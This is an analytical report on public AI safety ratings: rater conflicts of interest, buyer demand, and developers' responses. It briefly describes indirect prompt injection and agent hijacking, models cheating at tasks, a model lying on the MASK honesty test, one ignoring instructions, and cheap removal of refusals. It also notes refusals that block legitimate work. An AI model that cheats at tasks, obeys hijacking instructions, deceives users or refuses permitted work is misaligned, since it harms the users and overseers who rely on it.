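All three put Anthropic and OpenAI in the first two places, Google DeepMind third and xAI last. If the two product tests had ranked the developers at random, the chance of both matching the scorecard in this way would be only 1 in 144. The simplest explanation is that some companies put more work into safety, which affects their paperwork, their filters and their models' behaviour. If so, buyers can also learn something about products from a company scorecard.

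But four developers are a small sample, and the models differ between columns. Models from the same company also vary widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and more often than Grok 4.7. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more often than Gemini 4 Neon. A model's own score is therefore a better guide for customers than its developer's reputation.

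Some raters also share indicators, evidence or tests, so their agreement means less than it seems to. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied much of the evidence, so Anthropic's first place in both ratings is closer to one finding than two. The institute also counts results from several existing benchmarks, including those of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes an index that averages six tests of risky behaviour into a score from 0 to 100. If one of those tests were faulty, the error could affect both CAIS's ranking and the institute's.

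The clearest disagreement is within Gray Swan's tracker. One of its benchmarks measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test, although they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on another. The tests measure different behaviors, so a model can ignore a stranger's instructions and still take shortcuts when following its owner's. A company whose agents read emails from the public might reasonably choose Google, while one that lets agents work unsupervised in its accounts might choose OpenAI.

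Moonshot's results also differed between tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second in Arena's test of dangerous requests, but Arena compared it only with other open-weight models, so second place may not be very impressive. In Gray Swan's cheating test, Moonshot's open-weight model was among the worst, along with those of Nvidia and Z.ai, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

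The security company F5's leaderboard is harder to reconcile with the table. It ranks Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models, with a score of 93.31 out of 100 (F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*). FAR.AI tested the earlier Grok 4.5, and xAI may have improved its safeguards since. The two raters also used different attacks, and a model can resist common attacks but still be vulnerable to combinations of them. Gray Swan did test Grok 4.7, but for cheating, which can happen without an attacker.

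To combine such results into one grade, someone would have to decide how much cheating is as bad as a successful attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which improving one aspect of responsible AI made another worse, such as safety gains that reduced accuracy, and finds no agreed way to settle these trade-offs. This weakens the pressure that any single rating puts on developers, since most large developers can find at least one table in which they do well and advertise that.

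### Who pays the raters?

Taxpayers and insurers pay for American car crash ratings, and insurers benefit when cars are safer. AI has no large group of funders with the same interest. Its raters depend on donations, investment or sales, often from people and companies close to the industry.

The Future of Life Institute gets most of its money from donations, including cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Anthropic tops the index. But xAI got an F, even though its founder, Elon Musk, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, years before he started the company. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. The reviewers gave the grades, but the institute's staff chose the indicators and collected the evidence.

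FAR.AI is a non-profit too, and has received grants from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. It also helps developers test their safeguards. Developers who work with FAR.AI may do better on its leaderboard because they have fixed the faults it found, or merely because they know its methods.

Gray Swan has a more direct conflict because it sells private evaluations to AI developers and could lose a customer by publishing a harsh report. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first in the cheating test. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, yet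 it published very poor results for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is some evidence that it doesn't favour its partners.

Gray Swan may also be ranking one of its own products. On 2 December it added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet" to the Gray Swan tracker. If that version carries Gray Swan's protection, the company is scoring its own product alongside its competitors'. F5 has a similar interest, since it sells AI security products and benefits when customers worry about unprotected models.

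Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private benchmarking to businesses, including AI companies. Nvidia and Microsoft helped draw up its list of risks, and Meta has a stake in some of its materials. Meta also created CyberSecEval and owns almost half of Scale, the company behind FORTRESS, so it could know those tests better than its competitors do. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in both Arena and Thinking Machines, whose model came first in Arena's agent test. Member companies, including several that build AI models, fund MLCommons, and Stanford's AI institute has paying corporate members.

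None of these ties shows that anyone changed a score. A rater could more easily favor a developer it has ties to by choosing which risks to test or which results to publicize, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Gray Swan has 17 benchmarks, for instance, and Google would have looked much better if the press had led with the prompt injection results.

Critics have found similar ties among the organizations that examine models at developers' invitation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes shared staff and donors among members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve such organizations. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's rules on independence overlook pending job offers and can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

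One member, Transluce, discloses more about its funding than most charities would. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. Readers can use these figures to decide which findings to check more carefully, though not to tell whether the findings are biased.

Raters who test models as ordinary customers don't need a developer's permission, so they are less vulnerable if a developer is unhappy with them. The Future of Life Institute is more vulnerable because companies can stop answering its survey. xAI answered the previous survey but not the current one, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. The institute still graded all four companies and gave three of them failing grades.

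## Do the buyers of AI choose safer models?

Companies that buy AI seem willing to pay for models that keep their data secure and do the job reliably. There is little sign that they pay extra for a model that refuses to help criminals. Direct evidence is limited, because surveys rarely separate safety from data security, and experiments on safety labels involve small sums or measure only what people intend to do.

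### Who suffers when a model fails

Which failures hurt the buyer depends partly on who is buying.

| Buyer | Failures that hurt the buyer | Failures that mostly hurt others |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Bad medical advice, leaked conversations, flattery that encourages bad decisions | Fake sexual images, fraudulent messages |
| Company building on a model | Hijacked agents, leaked customer data, insecure code | Help with hacking or weapons for the model's other users |
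| Government agency | The same as for a company, plus leaked secrets | Help with crimes, although preventing crime may be the government's job |

Consumers may not notice some of the failures that hurt them. A chatbot that praises a bad decision is pleasant to talk to, so its user may prefer it to a more candid one.

Companies are most exposed to the risks of an unsafe model when they use it as an agent. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, explains that an indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, may lead the agent to send out the company's data or run malicious code. But a company that buys a model loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model for a crime. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) say that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026, reportedly with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek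 model. The banks could have suffered this attack even if they had bought the safest model on the market.

Even in government, which should care about harm to the public, an official who buys a chatbot for a tax office will probably be judged on how well it answers tax questions.

### What companies say they look for

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz regularly surveys executives at large companies about the AI they buy. The firm is an investor in OpenAI, so it gains when companies choose closed models. Its survey of 100 chief information officers, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. One executive said that most models now did most tasks well enough, so price mattered more.

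Many of these companies used public benchmarks as a first filter and then ran their own trials. This is encouraging for raters because it suggests that companies can make published scores part of how they buy. But Wang and colleagues gave the chatbot ranking from Arena (then called LM Arena) as their example, and a model can win users' votes without being safe.

In January, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported the next survey, which covered 100 executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies. Over a third preferred closed models, citing the models' speed of improvement, a shortage of in-house AI staff, and data security. Anthropic had gained more ground than any other leading developer since May 2025. Executives who used its models for programming and data analysis credited the models' growing capability, so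 the gains may not have been a reward for safety, even though Anthropic also tops the Future of Life Institute's scorecard.

Other surveys had similar results. Cisco, which sells equipment for AI, published IDC's *Enterprise AI for Competitive Advantage in a Data Driven World*, which lists security, cost and accuracy as executives' top concerns. In a survey by the research firm Futurum, 52% of organizations emphasized a vendor's expertise and 45% considered price important.

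"Security" in these surveys seems mostly to mean protecting the company's own data and systems, so an executive can put security first and still choose a model that will write a fraudulent email for anyone who asks. The samples may also be unusual. Andreessen Horowitz did not pick the executives it surveyed at random, and it warns that they may come from companies further ahead with AI than most.

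### Would people pay for a label?

People often say they value safety or privacy and then decline to pay for it, so experiments with real money are more informative than surveys. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 610 participants in a simulated online shop, where 50 coins were worth a dollar. Participants could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins, or share personal data with an AI system and get a basket worth 35. If they shared, there was a risk that the data would leak to a seller, who would then charge them 30 coins more for something else.

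Participants then bid from 0 to 30 coins for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the label at that price, so people had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the label was worth. The label could not be worth more than 15 coins in money, because anyone worried about a leak could take the standard basket and lose only 15. The average bid was 17.7 coins among people who had used the AI in the first round and 13.6 among those who had not.

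Erlei and colleagues see this as strong demand for trustworthy labels, but there are reasons to doubt that reading. Fifteen coins was also the middle of the permitted range, so people who guessed would have bid about that much on average. Bids were also similar in a version of the experiment where the extra charge came from a lottery and no data could leak, so participants may have been bidding more to avoid losing money than to protect their privacy. People who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins, while those who lost the lottery did not, which suggests that publicized leaks could increase demand for labels.

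How precisely participants knew the risk also mattered. When they knew it was 30%, about half used the AI, both in the lottery version and in the version where it could leak their age, gender and income. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, 56% used it in the lottery version but only 34% did in the leak version. Clear safety scores might therefore make people more willing to use AI in general, which would help careless developers as well as careful ones unless the scores also showed which developers were careful.

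*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a larger experiment on warnings about flattery. Its 2,610 participants saw either no label or one of three increasingly severe warning labels, which had only small effects. The mildest, which said only that the system was an AI, made no detectable difference. A label disclosing the flattery lowered people's intention to use the system again by 0.15 standard deviations, which put the average person who saw it at about the 44th percentile of the group without a label. The labels did little to stop the AI's advice from influencing people, and some participants who meant to stay away might have gone back.

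In both experiments the person at risk was the user. Neither shows what people would pay to protect strangers.

### What companies bought

The Republican chairs of the two House committees published their report on Chinese AI in November 2026. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems. The committees wanted to warn against these models, so they had little reason to make the companies' motives look sensible.

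Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models at a cost of at least $5,000 each. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test* reports that the company sent simpler code reviews to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Claude Fable 5, and that one of its teams said this pairing beat its existing system at a lower cost. DoorDash cited its own test and advertised quality and price.

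*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the security expert Mark Montgomery as saying that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". That seems too harsh on Airbnb, which runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, a measure the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Airbnb could protect that data without paying for a different model, so the developer of a safer model would have gained nothing from its caution.

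On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch easily between models, the share of text handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Their total usage still nearly tripled in those six months because the market grew so fast. OpenRouter accounted for only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models in 2025, and its customers are probably more willing to switch than most.

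### How safe were the cheap models?

Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on safety tests, though not always. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a robot that looks after patients. The median rate of safety violations was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Older models also did worse, so the gap may partly reflect the age of the models in each group. *aiXamine* (2025) found that several open models matched or beat closed ones on its safety tests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) concluded that the developers of three open-weight model families, Alibaba's Qwen, Z.ai's GLM and Mistral, put more emphasis on safety in 2025.

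Some of the weaknesses should worry the companies that use these models. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had repeatedly ignored instructions in tests (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Other weaknesses would matter little to a food delivery company. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking without objecting (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

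Buyers who wanted to compare the safety of models could have found some scores. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists public leaderboards for harmful content, false statements, resistance to attacks and agent safety. But the scores were scattered, and a company might not have found one for the model it was considering. *HugSelect* (2026) describes basic information that model repositories may show, such as a model's task, licence, size and number of downloads. The Gray Swan tracker and the Artificial Analysis index, which compare many current models, appeared only after the House report. The companies' choices therefore don't show that they would ignore a clear, up-to-date safety score.

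CAISI published its comparison of DeepSeek with American models in September 2025, but buyers may have suspected a political motive. NIST announced the comparison with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

Customers who use a model through another company's product could know even less about it. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Chinese model from Moonshot, which became public only when an outside developer discovered it. Until then, a Cursor customer who wanted to check the underlying model's safety record would not have known which model to look up.

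### Reputation, purchasing rules and insurance

Some evidence suggests that buyers will pay for reliability. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled nearly 80% of the text on OpenRouter, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word) and open models cost $0.23. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports that buyers' reasons for choosing closed models include worries about reliability, security and regulation, but also the cost of switching and mistaken beliefs about how well open models perform. Only part of the higher price is therefore a reward for safety.

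This preference for closed models has weakened, at least on OpenRouter. The four big American developers' closed models handled 23% of the text in July 2026. If prices had stayed at their 2025 levels and all other models had cost $0.23, that 23% would still have brought in about 71% of the money. The four developers would have lost the cheap, simple work and kept much of the valuable work. This fits DoorDash's practice of giving harder code to the expensive model. It also suggests that buyers pay for capability, which is hard to separate from reliability.

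Banks, hospitals and public bodies have stricter needs. They want auditable records, rules on where their data goes, and a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded model comes with none of these. A careful developer can win business by offering them, but they are mostly contract terms, and a developer could agree to all of them without improving the model.

Purchasing rules could create demand more directly by requiring test results, as some face recognition contracts already do. Trade advice is moving this way, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells buyers to ask AI suppliers for current evaluation results and independent tests. Government rules have often had other aims. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as model cards, mainly to prevent political bias. The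 House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Such a ban would give Chinese developers no reason to make their models safer, since a better score would not win back the sale, and would shield American developers from some competition.

The committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would be more useful to raters. With such a list, Cursor's customers could have looked up scores for Moonshot's model.

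Insurance discounts could reward buyers for choosing models with better safety ratings, even if the buyers never read the ratings. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year to insure against its AI agents' mistakes, and the insurer takes 20% off for a model that is harder to hijack. That model would save the company $40,000 a year, and its developer could raise the price by part of that amount. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, against losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool first. But an insurer that does its own assessment has less need for a public rating, and it is unclear how many insurers use one. Insurers also care only about losses they might have to cover, which would rarely include crimes a stranger commits with the same model.

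### Which kinds of safety buyers reward

Buyers probably reward data protection and reliable behaviour, and companies that use agents have good reason to reward resistance to hijacking. Buyers have much less reason to reward a model for refusing to help with weapons or hacking. They may even avoid a model that refuses, because refusals sometimes block legitimate work. For example, a company that tests its own network for weaknesses needs a model that will attack it.

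Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly fits this pattern. CAISI found that its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. Yet it seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting both agent hijacking and jailbreaks. Resisting jailbreaks mostly protects people other than the customer, so customers' interests can't be the whole explanation.

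Law-abiding customers who choose an open-weight model for its refusals might achieve little, because a criminal could still remove them. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites an estimate from the House report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for $4,400.

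## Have AI developers changed their practice after being rated?

Developers have published documents and answered questions when raters asked, sometimes within months. It is hard to find a case where a developer did something expensive because of a rating. Some practices that raters praised have since disappeared, and four leading companies have weakened promises to stop development if it became too dangerous.

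### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The table shows how companies' grades have changed since the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first of the scorecard's four editions.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
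| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) |
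| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Number of reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The average grade for the six companies rated in every edition rose from 1.25 to 1.74 in the first year, then slipped to 1.63. Some of this movement probably comes from changes in the index. Only four reviewers sat on all four panels, and because each reviewer's grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether new members were stricter than the people they replaced. The latest edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its conduct stayed the same.

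DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved in seven, although the company never published a safety framework. In December 2025 the reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI content, which may explain part of the increase. A change of half a point is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed its practices.

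OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by 0.03 points. If four experts grade each domain, one expert giving a B− instead of a B in one domain lowers the total score by about 0.0125 points, so three such decisions would be enough to cause the drop. The Future of Life Institute still gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage of its July 2026 report.

Meta's rise from F to D+ is larger and went in the same direction in every edition. Most of it came from paperwork. Meta's grade for its safety framework went from F to C−, and its grades for governance and for sharing information also rose. But its grade for risk assessment was D+ in both the first and the latest edition, and its grade for current harms slipped from D to D−. (The current-harms domain now counts incidents, which hurt Meta because of its record on children's safety.)

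xAI went the other way, and part of the reason is that it stopped answering the institute's survey. Between December 2025 and July 2026 its grade for information sharing fell from C to D and its grade for governance from D to F. If the institute rounds domain grades as it rounds overall ones, those two domains account for between a third and five-sixths of the total fall. Both depend heavily on what a company reveals about itself, and the survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing alone. The reviewers had other complaints too. They criticized xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

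### Advice that companies took, and advice they didn't

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index listed improvements that each company could make with fairly modest effort. Later editions show whether the companies made them.

The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. The institute says that five months later Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of theirs, and Anthropic had promised to release a public version. By July 2026 Anthropic had published its policy, but the other three had not. This is probably the best evidence that the index influences developers, because the request was specific and Anthropic met it within a year. But Anthropic also had a legal reason to publish, because a California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects employees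 who report serious AI risks. OpenAI had published its policy only after journalists revealed that it contained very restrictive clauses, so in that case the pressure came from the press.

The institute also told xAI to bring its draft safety framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. xAI published a fuller version the following month. But Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this version was six months late, since xAI had promised it to governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. xAI probably couldn't have written it all in a few weeks, so the rating may at most have sped it up. The reviewers gave xAI's framework a D+ both before and after the new version.

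Companies have responded to the index most clearly by completing its survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so for the December 2025 edition, and Meta for the July 2026 edition, after the institute urged it to. No law or lawsuit would explain their participation. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and the article gives no example of a decision that the survey changed. Mistral rejected the grading altogether, telling Axios that businesses using its open-weight models can add whatever safety controls they need. A company that thinks the grading is unfair has little reason to change its practice to earn a better grade.

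Companies responded less to more demanding requests. In July 2025 the institute asked every company for a first concrete plan, however imperfect, for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A year later its reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy. No company has scored higher than D+ for existential safety in any edition.

Anthropic also moved away from two practices for which it had been praised. In July 2025 the institute commended it for running the only trials that tested whether its AI helped human participants with tasks related to biological weapons, and for not training its models on users' data. By December, Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment included no such trial, and the company had moved towards training on users' conversations by default. Its overall score still rose slightly in the edition that recorded both changes.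 By July 2026 no company in the index had run a trial of this kind for its flagship model.

### Transparency scores rose, then fell

The first edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023, gave ten companies scores from 12 to 54 out of 100, with an average of 37. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, hoped that comparing companies would motivate them to disclose more.

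In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), companies scored an average of 58 on the same 100 indicators used in the previous edition seven months earlier. All eight companies that appeared in both editions improved, by between 1 point (OpenAI) and 50 points (AI21 Labs).

However, the researchers searched for the information themselves in 2023, whereas in 2024 they asked companies to write reports. Companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added an average of 14.2 points to their scores. Without these disclosures the average score would have been about 44. Some of the new information was substantial. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Other disclosures required almost nothing of the company, such as a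 statement that it had not hired outside workers to label its data.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for an effect of the first rating by comparing newcomers with companies that had already been rated, much as the follow-up to *Gender Shades* did. The six newcomers averaged 57.5, only one point less than the other eight. If a poor score in 2023 had driven the improvement, newcomers should have scored much lower. The invitation to write a report therefore seems to have mattered more than the earlier score. But the comparison is rough, because newcomers could read the 2023 criteria before writing their reports, four of the six had released open-weight models, whose developers tend to score higher, and five of the 19 companies the researchers approached did not take part.

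Some developers told the researchers that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. This is among the most direct evidence that a public rating can work through the market. It is limited because the researchers did not say how many developers gave this reason, and because the customers asked about transparency rather than safety in particular.

The gains did not last. In 2025 the average score fell to just under 41, and only seven companies wrote reports, down from 14. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall is due to stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. The list of companies also changed.

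However, some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024 AI21 Labs published figures for its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it published none of these for the model's successor. Disclosing something about one model doesn't commit a company to disclosing it about the next, so a rater may have to persuade the company again every year.

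*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* led to at least one new disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 many companies promised the US government that they would protect their models' parameters from theft, but by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about how they did so. The index included a question about this, and 8 of its 13 companies now describe their measures. The researchers credit the index with prompting some of those descriptions. A description doesn't make a model harder to steal, however, unless the company improved its security before writing it.

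Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. If so, a rating might push the worst performers to improve without giving the others a reason to do more. xAI is an exception even to the effect on the worst performers, since it tied for last place in this index and then got an F in the other one.

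### Four companies weaken their promises to pause

A rating is most useful if it makes a company do something that hurts its business. Safety frameworks used to contain such a commitment. If a company lacked adequate safeguards for a model that had become dangerous enough, it would stop developing or releasing the model until it had them.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped safety pledges. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pledge it made in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its pledge.

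Anthropic has explained its reasons in the most detail. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. But a rule that severely penalizes a company for honest test results could well corrupt the tests, and removing it might make them more trustworthy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave the simpler reason that Anthropic couldn't bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, but these explanations come from Anthropic's own people.

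Kaplan's reason is somewhat persuasive, because if one company pauses while its rivals carry on, another developer, perhaps a less careful one, will build the dangerous model anyway. Since then Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided other leading companies, including those in China, do the same under rules everyone can verify, but neither has offered to go first.

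A grade was probably worth too little to Anthropic to have saved the pledge. Around the time the company dropped it, its sales were reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year. Under the assumptions used earlier for an invented developer, one grade would be worth at most $100 million a year to a company of that size. Losing 5% of a year's sales to a pause would cost it about $1 billion.

The panel's average grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B−, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's grade rose from D+ to C−, OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. The new frameworks had improved in other ways. Anthropic's, for example, now provides for outside review of its risk reports. When a scorecard averages many indicators, a company can make up for dropping its most demanding promise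 by adding several easier ones.

### Can one careful company pull up the rest?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can improve safety, an idea it calls a "race to the top". If one company shows that a leading model can also be safe, customers, job applicants and lawmakers will expect the same from its rivals. Ratings should help, because they make it easier to see which companies are ahead on safety.

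The best evidence that developers have changed their practice after being rated is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. The next month, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, partly to encourage a race to the top, scored six companies against 42 practices that the British government recommended (*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*). Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta last with 48%, and only Anthropic had a safety framework. About two years later, twelve developers had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

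However, governments were also pressing companies to make these changes. The six companies published the policies that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored at the British government's request, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already preparing their frameworks. Meta published its framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic and in the month that xAI had set as its own deadline after the Seoul summit. The F that Meta had received for safety frameworks two months earlier may have embarrassed it, but a promise to governments better explains the date.

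Competition probably works best at correcting faults that customers notice. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the rush to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better tools for controlling them. This is plausible for faults such as cheating at programming tasks, which annoy paying customers.

Critics of the race to the top accept much of this, but they argue that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody will be reckless, and one reckless company may be enough to cause a disaster. They therefore want legal minimum standards as well. The AI Safety Index supports them on this point, since three companies failed in July 2026 and one of those, xAI, had got worse.

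As frameworks spread from one company to the next, so did clauses that let a company relax its rules if a competitor relaxes its own. Under such clauses, the least careful leading developer can set the standard for the others.

### What companies disclose, promise and spend

A company can publish more without promising more, and promise more without spending anything. Ratings based on documents mostly detect the first two.

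xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule. The company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a programming model that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. A rater who read only the framework would have given it credit for a measurable threshold.

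OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026, when it classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI's framework then required extra safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the model was released.

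Companies' treatment of whistleblowers can also fall short of what they promise. The institute's reviewers found that Meta's written policy was reasonable, but that the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing it.

Very little is known about how much developers spend on safety. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, only IBM and Writer disclosed what their flagship model had cost to build. IBM put the cost of its Granite model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good settings, $2 million for the main training run and $2 million for later training and experiments. IBM was the most transparent company in the index, but it didn't say how much of this was for safety, so outsiders have little basis for estimating what the other companies spend on it.

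A promise about computing power is hard to check for the same reason. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. The team it set up for this work reportedly did not get its promised share, and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024. OpenAI could still say that it has until 2027 and that other teams' work counts. It has not published figures showing whether it is on course.

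Even if spending rose after a rating, other causes could explain it. Five companies published fuller safety frameworks in the months before the July 2026 index, but they also faced approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Laws can also have perverse effects. According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner framework to comply with it and kept its more detailed one voluntary. Lawsuits are another powerful cause. In December 2025 the institute urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do more to prevent psychological harm to users. Families have sued both OpenAI and Google over suicides, so if either company now spends more on protecting distressed users, the lawsuits are a likelier reason than the grade. The reviewers also mention a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which would concern any company's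 board.

### An experiment that could isolate the effect

There are too few leading developers to rate half of them at random and compare the two groups. But each developer has many practices, so a rater could instead rate a random selection of those and compare them with the rest.

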